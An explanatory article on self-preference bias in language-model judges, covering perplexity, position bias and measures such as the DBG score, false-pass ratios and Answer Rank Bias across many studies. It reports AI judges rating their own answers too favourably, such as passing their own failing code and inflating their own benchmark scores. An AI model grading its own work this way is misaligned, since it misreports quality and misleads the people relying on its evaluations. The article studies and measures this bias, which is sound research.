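# Self-preference in language model judges and the familiarity of a model's own text

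## Language models as judges, and what perplexity measures

Self-preference is the tendency of a language model, when it grades text, to rate its own writing more favourably than text by other authors. A language model is a program trained to continue text; chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models with further training on dialogue. Researchers and companies now also use these models to grade written answers, very often ones written by other models. The model that grades is called the judge, and the model that wrote the text is called the author model. Words such as "prefer" and "favour" describe a pattern in the judge's verdicts without implying a cause, and most of the research tries to find out what that cause is.

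Researchers began using language models as judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and a program that can check a multiple-choice answer cannot grade a travel blog post or an explanation of fiscal policy. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) argued for letting models grade such answers. Their benchmark, MT-Bench, has 80 open-ended, two-part questions. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both named a winner, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. These percentages overstate the judge's reliability because some agreement happens by chance. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, the newest released in March 2026, on MT-Bench and corrected for chance. The best, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the human label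 85% of the time but scored only 0.51 on Cohen's kappa, a scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Language model judges are used to train models as well as to rank them. A judge's verdict can serve as the reward that pushes a model towards some answers and away from others. A model can also grade its own drafts, then revise them or train on the ones it graded highest. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, warn that such a model may improve by its own assessment without getting better at the task.

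### Formats, and the trouble with order

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers, then names the better answer or declares a tie. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models under test, so large comparisons require many judgments. Numerical scoring requires fewer, because the judge reads one answer at a time and gives it a mark, say from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues noted that such marks can fail to reflect small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. In the third format, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion in a list called a rubric. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an answer loses points for meeting some of them. Where the criteria are as simple as "no commas", a program can check each of the judge's verdicts. On a test with criteria of this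 kind, Pombal and colleagues found clearly stronger self-preference in pairwise comparison than in the other two formats.

Any of these prompts may also include a worked solution for the judge to mark against. Zheng and colleagues tried this because GPT-4 did badly at marking mathematics. They showed it a pair of answers to each of ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it marked a wrong answer as correct. When told to solve each problem before marking, it failed in 6 of 20, and its working often repeated the mistake in an answer it had been shown. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem without seeing the answers, then added its solution to the marking prompt, it failed in 3 of 20.

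Pairwise comparison is prone to position bias, a tendency to favour the answer in a particular position. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which gave two answers of similar quality, and then had judges compare them in both orders. GPT-4 preferred the same answer in both orders in 65.0% of cases and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 23.8%. Those models date from 2023, but newer ones also show the bias. Norman and colleagues measured how far the share of verdicts for the first answer, over both orders, was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. For the median judge, swapping the answers changed the verdict on 9% of MT-Bench items and 17% of items in the harder JudgeBench. The researchers had switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, so the figures may differ for judges that reason before they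 answer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that verdicts failed to reverse properly after a swap in 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a lighter Google model, and in 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

The bias also depends on the material. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a modest position bias of 0.041 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which used summaries of news articles, order changed the same model's verdict in 908 cases, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second. Position bias is worst when two answers are close in quality, according to the review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), and this may explain some of the difference.

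If the judge's own answer always came second and the judge favoured the second position, the result would look exactly like self-preference. Researchers therefore show each pair twice, once in each order, but they combine the two verdicts in different ways. Zheng and colleagues counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and called everything else a tie. Pombal and colleagues also counted a win if an answer won in one order and tied in the other. Others average the two scores.

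Averaging a judge's probabilities over both orders cancels its lean towards one position but can understate its preference between the texts. Suppose a judge gives the better of two texts a probability of 0.99 when it stands second and 0.10 when it stands first. The average is 0.545, which is close to indifference. If position and quality each add a fixed amount to the log-odds of a verdict, the same judge without its lean would have given the better text about 0.77. *OSCAR* (2026) reports this effect in real data. After averaging over both orders, the measured sensitivity of Meta's Llama 4 Scout to quality was only 54% of its value with position properly modelled. A strong position bias can thus hide any preference a judge has, including one for its own text.

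Scoring one text at a time does not fully avoid the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) shuffled the order in which a prompt listed the five possible scores. A judge unaffected by the order would pick each position 20% of the time. When scoring news summaries, Google's Gemma 3 27B picked the last score listed 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5% of the time.

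### From next-token probability to perplexity

A judge model generates its verdict as text, so each word of the verdict has a probability. In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025) used these probabilities instead of recording only which answer the judge named. They divided the probability of "A" at the point where the judge gives its verdict by the sum of the probabilities of "A" and "B". This gave a score between 0 and 1, which they averaged over both orders of the answers. Much of the debate about self-preference concerns perplexity, which is calculated from the same kind of probabilities over a whole text.

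A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every position, the model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before it. These probabilities add up to 1. To write, the system draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step. To measure an existing text by any author, one feeds it to the model and records the probability of the token that actually comes next at each position.

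The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers, and for a text of any length the product is tiny. Researchers therefore take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of a token is 0 if the model was certain of it and falls further below zero the less likely the token was. Perplexity is the average of these values over the N tokens of a text, with the sign reversed and the logarithm undone:

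$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

The sentences "Lightning never strikes twice." and "Lightning often strikes masts." each have five tokens, counting the full stop. The probabilities below are invented for the example.

| Position | First sentence | p | log p | Second sentence | p | log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lightning | 0.10 | −2.30 | Lightning | 0.10 | −2.30 |
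| 2 | never | 0.20 | −1.61 | often | 0.05 | −3.00 |
| 3 | strikes | 0.80 | −0.22 | strikes | 0.40 | −0.92 |
| 4 | twice | 0.90 | −0.11 | masts | 0.002 | −6.21 |
| 5 | . | 0.70 | −0.36 | . | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Sum | | | −4.60 | | | −13.12 |

The first sentence has an average log probability of −0.92, so its perplexity is exp(0.92), or about 2.5. The second has an average of −2.62 and a perplexity of about 13.8. The model's average uncertainty was therefore equivalent to a choice among two or three equally likely tokens for the first sentence, and among about fourteen for the second. The lowest possible perplexity is 1. One odd word, "masts", accounts for nearly half of the second sentence's summed log probability.

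Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, and usually on the prompt as well, because the question before an answer changes how predictable the answer is. From here on, a text is called "familiar" to a judge if it has low perplexity for that judge, even if the judge has never processed the text before.

A model's own text is usually familiar to it because the model chose the tokens using its own probabilities. For example, a model might give three possible tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model samples from these, the average perplexity at that position is about 2.2. If another author used the three tokens equally often, it would be about 4.2. But if an author always wrote the first token, it would be 1.4, lower than for the model's own writing. In general, the average surprise of a model's own samples depends only on the model's probabilities. For text from another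 source, it is the average surprise under the author's own probabilities plus a penalty for the mismatch between those probabilities and the model's. This penalty usually makes other text less familiar than the model's own, but a very predictable author's text can be more familiar. Own text and familiar text therefore overlap but are not the same, and experiments can try to separate them. Wataoka and colleagues tested the usual case on open models from 2023 and found that the models tended to give their own answers lower perplexity.

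They could not do the same for GPT-4, because OpenAI did not provide the necessary probabilities. Norman and colleagues reported in 2026 that most of the providers in their study still did not expose token probabilities, so studies that measure familiarity directly rely heavily on models whose weights anyone can download.

Low perplexity does not show that a text is true. In the example, the familiar sentence is a false proverb, while the unfamiliar one is correct. A model's probabilities reflect which words tend to follow others in its training text, so a common mistake can be as easy to predict as a common fact. Truth and predictability can still be correlated, especially when the prompt contains a source that the text has to match. In *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators*, Liu, Moosavi and Lin (2023) used twenty older models to score summaries by their probability given the article, then compared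 the scores with experts' ratings of factual consistency. The rank correlations ranged from −0.11 to 0.55, depending on the model. The link therefore exists for some models and tasks, but a judge that relied on it would often be wrong.

### The first reports, in 2023

Three groups described self-preference in 2023, under different names and using models that are now long out of date. Zheng and colleagues called it "self-enhancement bias", a term from social psychology. They compared each model's win rate on MT-Bench under model judges with its win rate under human judges. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one. However, both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues said they could not determine whether the bias was real because the data were limited and the differences small.

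Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, called self-preference "egocentric bias". They had fifteen models, later sixteen, answer 50 questions and then judge the answers in pairs, in both orders. When neutral labels such as "System Star" replaced the models' names, GPT-4 chose its own answer 78% of the time, compared with 24% expected from random picks. With the real names in the prompt, the figure dropped to 6%, but position bias also rose sharply and may account for much of the drop. The small model Koala's rate rose from 48% to 86% when real names were used. Koo and colleagues also acknowledged that the larger models' answers might simply have been better.

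The "narcissistic evaluators" of Liu and colleagues scored a summary by a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, and were not instructed to give a verdict. If the weights are equal and add up to 1, this score ranks texts exactly as perplexity does. Each model scored every author model's summaries of 500 news articles. Scores were highest when the scorer and author were the same model or closely related, especially when there was no human-written summary for comparison. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, so this result is close to what one would expect from the scoring formula. It cannot show that a judge asked for an opinion would behave the same way.

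These studies did not settle whether the judges' favour for their own text was undeserved. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) explains why. A judge that rates its own text above everyone else's may have written the best text, which is a problem for the designs of Koo and of Liu. A judge that rates its own text higher than people do may be lenient with all text, which is a problem for comparing win rates or scores against human ones.

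Six explanations have since emerged for why a judge favours its own text. The text may really be better and deserve the higher mark. Or, as Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, the judge may be unsure which answer is right, and might have favoured the same kind of wrong answer from any author. It may recognise the text as its own, with no name attached, and mark it up for that reason. It may favour any familiar text, including its own, "effectively equating textual quality with per-token likelihood", in the words of *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025). It may make the same mistake in checking an answer that the author model made in writing it, and so miss the error. Or it may respond to attribution, meaning what the prompt says or implies about who wrote the text, whether or not that is true.

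## Separating self-preference from better quality

A judge may give its own text a high mark because it favors its own writing, because the text is better, or because it is lenient with everyone. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) therefore defines self-preference as a model rating its own text above other authors' text when human annotators find the two equally good. Applying this definition requires an independent measure of each text's quality, and later studies differ mainly in where they get that measure.

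In an invented example, models A and B each answer the same question, and each then grades both answers out of 10.

| | Answer by A | Answer by B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 9 | 7 |
| Judge B | 8 | 6 |

Judge A gives its own answer 2 points more than it gives B's, and 1 point more than judge B gives it. Both comparisons make A look biased, but judge B also scores A's answer 2 points above its own, and judge A scores both answers 1 point higher than judge B does. The table therefore fits a simple explanation in which A writes better, A grades more leniently, and neither model favours itself.

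Now suppose that judge B gives its own answer 7 instead of 6. At least one judge is then favoring its own answer, because judge A scores A's answer 2 points above B's, while judge B scores it only 1 point above. The four scores don't show which judge is biased. B seems unbiased on both comparisons, since it still scores its own answer below A's and gives its own answer the same score as judge A does. But if A's answer is really 2 points better, B is biased, and if it is 1 point better, A is. Settling this requires a gold judgment, which is a verdict on quality from outside the pair.

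### Win rates and outside verdicts

The simplest measure of self-preference is a judge's raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which it picks its own answer. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports this rate for eleven open models from 2024. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents on maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and short programming tasks. The better a model was at a task, the more often it picked its own answer, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.82. Fair judges of unequal ability would produce the same pattern. Roytburg and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that wins every comparison with a much weaker one because its answers are better.

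Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, subtract an outside verdict from the judge's own. They call the result the DBG score, for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. Let δ be the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and the other answer, and let b be the extra credit that the judge gives its own. An unbiased judge picks the first answer with probability σ(δ), where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. The biased judge picks it with probability σ(δ + b). The DBG score is the average gap between the two over all questions x:

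$$\mathrm{DBG} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)\right]$$

A DBG score above zero indicates self-preference. The researchers calculate it by taking the judge's win rate for its own answers and subtracting the win rate those answers get from a panel of three models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3). Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of cases, while the panel preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5%. Qwen's score is therefore −2.2 points, which means that, if anything, it slightly underrated its own answers. Qwen would have looked slightly biased in its own favor if compared only with Llama, which preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of cases.

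The smallest judges had the largest DBG scores. When each Qwen2.5 model judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, the 0.5-billion-parameter version scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. The DBG score cannot separate bias from an inability to judge, so this gap does not show that small models are far more biased. A judge that picks at random gives its own answers half the wins, so if the panel gives those answers 8%, the DBG score is 42 points without any favouritism.

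The score also depends on the gap in quality between the two models' answers. Suppose a judge's preference for its own text adds 0.4 to the log-odds that it picks its own answer. This raises its win rate by about 10 points when the answers are equally good, but by only 1.6 points when its own answers would win 95% of the time anyway. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, had a DBG score of 0.6, against 2.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, which shares its base model. However, the panel gave QwQ 92.4% of the wins and Qwen only 60.2%. In log-odds, the two judges departed from the panel by nearly the same amount, about 0.09 for QwQ and 0.11 for Qwen. QwQ's 0.6 points also amount to only three verdicts out of 500.

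Finally, the panel's gold judgments may be wrong. Chen, Wang and colleagues asked people to compare 100 pairs of answers by the large and small versions of Llama 3.1. The larger model won 66% of the comparisons according to the panel and 63% according to people, but they agreed on only 74% of individual pairs.

Pairwise comparison at least removes general leniency, because a judge cannot prefer both answers. With numerical scores, leniency has to be estimated. Spiliopoulou and colleagues do this with a regression on human scores. Leaving aside an adjustment for the quality under assessment, such as helpfulness or completeness, their model for judge j is:

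$$\text{score} = a_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own text}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{relative's text}] + \text{error}$$

Here S is the human score, and each bracket is 1 if its description applies and 0 otherwise. The term a<sub>j</sub> is the judge's leniency, and β<sub>j</sub> measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Self-preference, γ<sub>j</sub>, is the extra score the judge gives its own text after these two terms are accounted for. Family preference, λ<sub>F</sub>, is the extra score it gives to text from models in the same developer's series. In one of their simulated examples, β is 0.8, γ is 0.25 and there is no general leniency. If people give 0.5 to both the judge's own text and another text, the judge gives 0.65 to its own and 0.40 to the other.

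Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models from 2023 and 2024 answer 596 prompts and then score all the answers. Three trained annotators also rated each answer on the relevant qualities. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own text higher than its human ratings warranted. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B scored its own text too low. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured answers from other models in their own families.

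The regression corrects for quality only as well as the human ratings measure it. All three annotators gave the same rating in 81% of cases, but the ratings were so lopsided that much of this agreement could be chance. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, averaged only 0.28. If a judge rewards its own text for a merit the annotators missed, the regression counts that reward as self-preference.

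### Legitimate and harmful self-preference

Some tasks have objectively correct answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues took pairs of answers to such tasks in which exactly one was correct, according to an answer key or program tests. When the judge picks its own answer, its self-preference is legitimate if that answer is correct and harmful if the other one is.

The legitimate self-preference ratio is the share of a judge's picks of its own answer that are correct. The harmful self-preference propensity is how often a judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong. On maths, 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's picks of its own answer were correct, but when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. On factual questions, it did so 73% of the time.

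The two results are compatible because a strong model is seldom wrong. For example, a judge's own answer might be the correct one in 90 of 100 pairs. If the judge picks its own answer in 88 of those 90 pairs and in 8 of the other 10, about 92% of its self-preference (88 of 96 choices) is legitimate, yet it rejects the better answer in 8 of the 10 pairs where its own is worse. This failure would barely show in a benchmark that reports only overall accuracy.

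Across the eleven judges, those that were better at maths and factual questions also had a higher harmful propensity. The relationship was weaker for code. Chen, Wei and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that grows with ability, and they stress that the harmful propensity far exceeds the overall win rate, which was 55% for Qwen2.5-72B on maths. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the overall rate includes pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, where a judge may reasonably declare a tie. A strong model also makes most of its mistakes on hard questions, where the judge might choose the wrong answer whoever had written it. The measure does not include how the judge treats another author's wrong answer, and the next section describes a control that does.

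These judges had to name the winner immediately. When they wrote out their reasoning first, their harmful propensity fell, and it was lowest in models trained for long reasoning. The effect was larger on maths and code than on factual questions, perhaps because reasoning lets a judge rework a calculation but does not supply missing facts.

### False passes for own and unrelated text

Pombal and colleagues compared a judge's mistakes about its own text with its mistakes about other authors' text. Twelve models from five developers, most of them released in 2025, both wrote and judged the texts. The judges decided whether each text met criteria that a program could check. Some criteria came from IFEval, an instruction-following test with 541 prompts. The others were the 5,685 tests for 177 programming problems from LiveCodeBench. For each test, the judge had to decide from the code whether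 it would pass.

A false pass occurs when the judge accepts a criterion that the text in fact fails. The researchers compared each judge's rate of false passes for its own text with its average rate for unrelated authors:

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{share of its own failures that the judge passes}}{\text{mean share of unrelated authors' failures that it passes}}$$

A ratio of 1 means the judge is equally lenient towards its own text and text from unrelated models. A judge that is lenient towards all models raises both the numerator and the denominator. The denominator excludes models from the judge's own family, so family preference cannot mask self-preference.

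The most extreme case was GPT-5 on LiveCodeBench. Its programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38.0%. Its average rate of false passes for the ten unrelated authors was 1.9%. Dividing the unrounded rates gives a ratio of 20.2, with a 95% interval from 16.6 to 24.6. The other judges had much lower ratios, as the following table shows. Its two percentage columns refer to LiveCodeBench.

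| Judge | Own failures passed | Unrelated authors' failures passed | Ratio, LiveCodeBench | Ratio, IFEval | Ratio, HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 1.47 | 1.54 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | 2.21 | 1.06 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 1.15 | 0.90 |
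| Gemma 3 4B | 13.9% | 9.0% | 1.54 | 1.03 | 1.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 1.12 | 0.71 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.2% | 67.8% | 1.17 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 30.4% | 28.1% | 1.08 | 1.05 | 1.06 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 | 1.08 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 1.30 | 1.12 |

GPT-5's ratio is so high largely because it made so few mistakes about other authors' programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, 38.0%, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also passed 22% of other authors' failures. Llama 4 Scout passed 79% of its own failures and has a ratio close to 1. GPT-5 is still a far better judge than Scout for catching bugs, since it gave the right verdict on 97% of criteria and Scout on 77%, but it is a much more worrying choice for ranking GPT-5 against its competitors.

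On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but Pombal and colleagues found only two statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 is based on 7 false passes among 32 failures, and its interval runs from 0.48 to 2.53. The IFEval results are therefore weak evidence of a small effect, while on LiveCodeBench the effect is clear for most judges and very large for two.

The large ratios may arise partly because better programmers make subtler mistakes, which are harder for any judge to catch. Pombal and colleagues found that this difficulty explains some of the effect but not all of it. They measured the twelve judges' average accuracy on each program. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests came from programs on which this accuracy was below 70%, compared with 19% for the small Gemma 3 4B. They then recalculated the ratios among programs of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 where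 average accuracy was between 50% and 60%, 14.7 in the next band and 7.4 in the band above that. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 and 2.0 in the first two of these bands, although it was higher in others. On tests that both GPT-5 and one similarly able model had failed, GPT-5's ratio was still between about 5 and 12, depending on the other model.

Results from a committee of judges also suggest that difficulty plays a part. The researchers took the majority vote of five judges, the largest from each developer, with GPT-5 representing OpenAI. The ratio dropped from 20.2 to 4.2 for GPT-5's programs and from 1.8 to 1.3 for Claude Sonnet's. On IFEval, the committee made no clear difference. Self-preference alone can't easily explain the remaining 4.2, because four of the five votes came from unrelated models and the committee still passed GPT-5's failures about four times as often as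 those of other developers' models. Subtle mistakes would have this effect on almost any panel. On tests that every model's program had failed, where the correct verdict was always "fail", the judges also agreed more often than chance would predict, so they must have passed some of the same failing programs.

Pombal and colleagues varied the reasoning effort of GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on IFEval and found that more reasoning did not lower the ratio. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.5 and 1.7, with wide intervals. Claude Sonnet was more accurate at each of three set levels of effort than at its default (92% versus 84%), but its ratio was also higher (about 1.6 versus 0.98). This need not contradict the finding that reasoning reduces harmful self-preference. If reasoning reduces false passes for all text but reduces them less for the judge's own, the judge makes fewer harmful mistakes but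 becomes more partial.

### Subjective criteria and the scores on HealthBench

On HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, no program can check whether an answer meets criteria such as a suitable tone, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five large judges as the gold judgment. By this standard, five of the twelve judges had ratios below 1, meaning they were harsher on their own failures than on those of unrelated models. The ratios ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5.

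Some of these ratios depended on which models were on the panel and which authors each judge was compared with. The panel included one model from each family, so the standard for measuring a judge came partly from a related model or the judge itself. When the researchers excluded OpenAI's model from the panel, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's rose to 1.67. When they compared each judge only with authors of similar quality, GPT-5's ratio fell to 1.38 and Claude Haiku's rose from 0.90 to 1.13. A ratio within about 0.2 of 1 on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence in either direction, but GPT-5's self-preference and the Llama models' harshness remained after both changes.

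To see how much the bias could change a benchmark result, the researchers took each judge's total score for each author and subtracted the panel's score. They then subtracted the judge's average difference across all authors to remove general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B gave itself a bonus of 10.9 points and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. Developers often compete over smaller margins. Gemma 3 4B also gave Gemma 3 12B an extra 8.5 points and marked GPT-5 down by 12.5, so the choice between Gemma 3 4B and GPT-5 as judge could reverse a ranking.

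Even this calculation corrects only for the judge's leniency, not for an author whose text most judges overrate, a problem visible in the invented table. Llama 4 Scout gave its own text a bonus of 2.6 points, which is smaller than the bonuses Scout received from some unrelated judges, such as Gemma 3 12B (5.9 points) and Qwen 3 4B (6.9). GPT-5's bonus to itself is stronger evidence of self-preference, because nine of the eleven other judges scored GPT-5 below the panel's level and the other two, both Claude models, raised it by less than 2 points.

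The bias also depended on the kind of criterion. In a regression on the HealthBench verdicts, judges were especially prone to overrate their own text on criteria about communication and about when to refer a patient to emergency care. They were also slightly more prone to do so on negative criteria, where an answer loses points if the judge finds a particular fault in it.

### One answer, many judges

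*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions that US doctors had asked while treating patients. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers from best to worst. The answers were shown in random order and without author names. The paper's measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer received from the seven other models minus the rank it received from the model that wrote it. Because the measure compares rankings of the same answer, a model does not get a high value merely for writing well. Leniency cannot affect it either, since every judge has to assign the same eight ranks.

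All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the outside judges did, by an average of 1.22 places. The researchers also calculated two simpler measures, the raw win rate and the difference between the score a judge gave its own answer and the average outside score for that answer, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Judge | Answer Rank Bias (places) | Difference in score | Own win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
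| GPT-5.6 Sol | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | +0.32 | +0.00 | 18.8% |

A judge can seem to favor its own answers by one measure and undervalue them by another. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than outside judges did, yet ranked them more than two places higher, because it marked strictly in general but less strictly when marking itself. Claude Opus 5 had the highest win rate, but the other judges also considered its answers the best. The Qwen models rarely ranked their own answers near the top, so a study that counted only wins would have found no self-preference in them.

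The average can also be checked with arithmetic. If all eight judges agreed on the order, each place would go to one judge's own answer, and the average place that judges gave themselves would be 4.5. The win rates in the table imply an average of 3.4. The difference, 1.07 places, is slightly smaller than 1.22 because a judge that moves its own answer up also pushes other answers down, which worsens the ranks those answers get from outside judges. A judge with no self-preference could therefore get a slightly positive Answer Rank Bias if the other judges were biased. This might account for part of the smallest values, but not for the GPT models' values.

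Removing the scoring criteria from the prompt left the effect almost unchanged, at 1.26 places on a subset of 100 questions. In a second experiment, the models acted as doctors in 200 simulated consultations, and the effect was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places depending on how much of the conversation the judges read. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked first among the eight models when judges read two turns and last when they read eight. Its win rate for its own conversations mostly followed their quality, falling from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its Answer Rank Bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41.

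Ansari and colleagues cannot yet determine whether the judges were wrong. Doctors had not finished rating the answers, so the study uses the opinion of seven other models as its gold judgment. A judge might rank its own answer higher because it correctly recognises a recent treatment guideline that the others miss. Each model answered each question once, and each judge ranked the answers once, so the study does not measure how much the results vary between runs.

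The benchmark in *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) has 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. For each pair, a human annotator chose the better answer, or a tie, on five criteria. For pairs that included an answer by the judge's own model or a related model, the researchers measured whether the judge favoured that answer more than the annotators and a set of control judges did. The judge did so in nine of twelve combinations of judge and author model, by 5.2 to 11.0 percentage points.

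The largest value came from GPT-5 judging answers by GPT-4 from 2023, a model two years older from the same family. But judges did not reliably favour answers from their own family. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points and disfavoured GPT-4's by 7.0, and Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2. On average, the effect was strongest for overall quality (5.7 points) and naturalness (5.3), and weakest for safety (1.7), where the annotators had declared ties in about 95% of pairs.

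Only one annotator labelled each pair, although a second person reviewed the label, so some apparent bias could reflect an unusual human choice. The benchmark's results also suggest caution about studies that use models as the outside verdict. Its five best judges agreed with one another more than with the annotators (Cohen's kappa of 0.46 versus 0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the annotator disagreed. If judges share preferences that people do not, a panel of models may have them too, and a judge's preference for its own text will look smaller when measured against the panel than against people.

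## Whether an uncertain judge only looks self-preferring

When a judge picks its own wrong answer over a correct one, the mistake may have nothing to do with who wrote the answer. Roytburg and colleagues object to earlier studies on these grounds. Researchers count harmful self-preference only on questions that the judge answered wrongly. A model that could not solve a question is probably also bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them, so it will vote for some wrong answers. The wrong answer in these comparisons is always the judge's own, so every mistaken vote looks like self-preference.

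They compare the judge to a student who failed to solve a problem on paper and then sees it again as a multiple-choice question. The student may guess or use a shallow rule. A judge that guessed would vote for its own wrong answer about half the time, and researchers would record a harmful propensity of 50% even though the judge had no preference.

This argument needs evidence that a judge does equally badly with other authors' wrong answers. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one, so a model might spot the flaw in someone else's attempt at a problem that it got wrong itself.

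Roytburg and colleagues concentrate on wrong answers because only these can earn a judge undeserved credit. Let A be the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better. Let h be the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and l the same probability when it is better. The judge's votes for itself then exceed its true wins by:

$$\text{bias} = (1-A)\,h - A\,(1-l)$$

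Suppose A is 0.8, h is 0.6 and l is 0.95. The judge gains 12 points by voting for its own bad answers and loses 4 by rejecting some of its good ones, so its bias is 8 points. If l were 0.85, the loss would also be 12 points and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still vote for its own bad answers 60% of the time. They therefore test h separately.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

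The control, which they call the Evaluator Quality Baseline, works like this:

1. Take a question that the judge answered wrongly and a rival model answered correctly. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it votes for its own.
2. Find other models that also got the question wrong. Their answers are the proxy answers.
3. Put a proxy answer in place of the judge's own. Keep the question and the rival's answer, and record the probability that the judge votes for the proxy. If there are several proxies, average over them.
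4. Subtract the probability for the proxies from the probability for the judge's own answer.
5. Repeat this for every question the judge got wrong, and test whether the average difference is above zero.

On tasks with no answer key, a "wrong" answer is one that the gold judgment ranks below the rival's. If s is the probability of a vote for the first answer named, the difference for question x and the test statistic over N questions are:

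$$d(x) = s(\text{own},\text{rival}) - \overline{s(\text{proxy},\text{rival})}, \qquad t = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(d)/N}}$$

The test is one-sided, so a p-value near 1 means the judge voted for its own wrong answers less often than for the proxies. Pombal and colleagues also compare a judge's mistakes about its own text with its mistakes about other text, but in their main ratio the two sets come from different questions. In this test, both votes concern the same question and the same rival answer.

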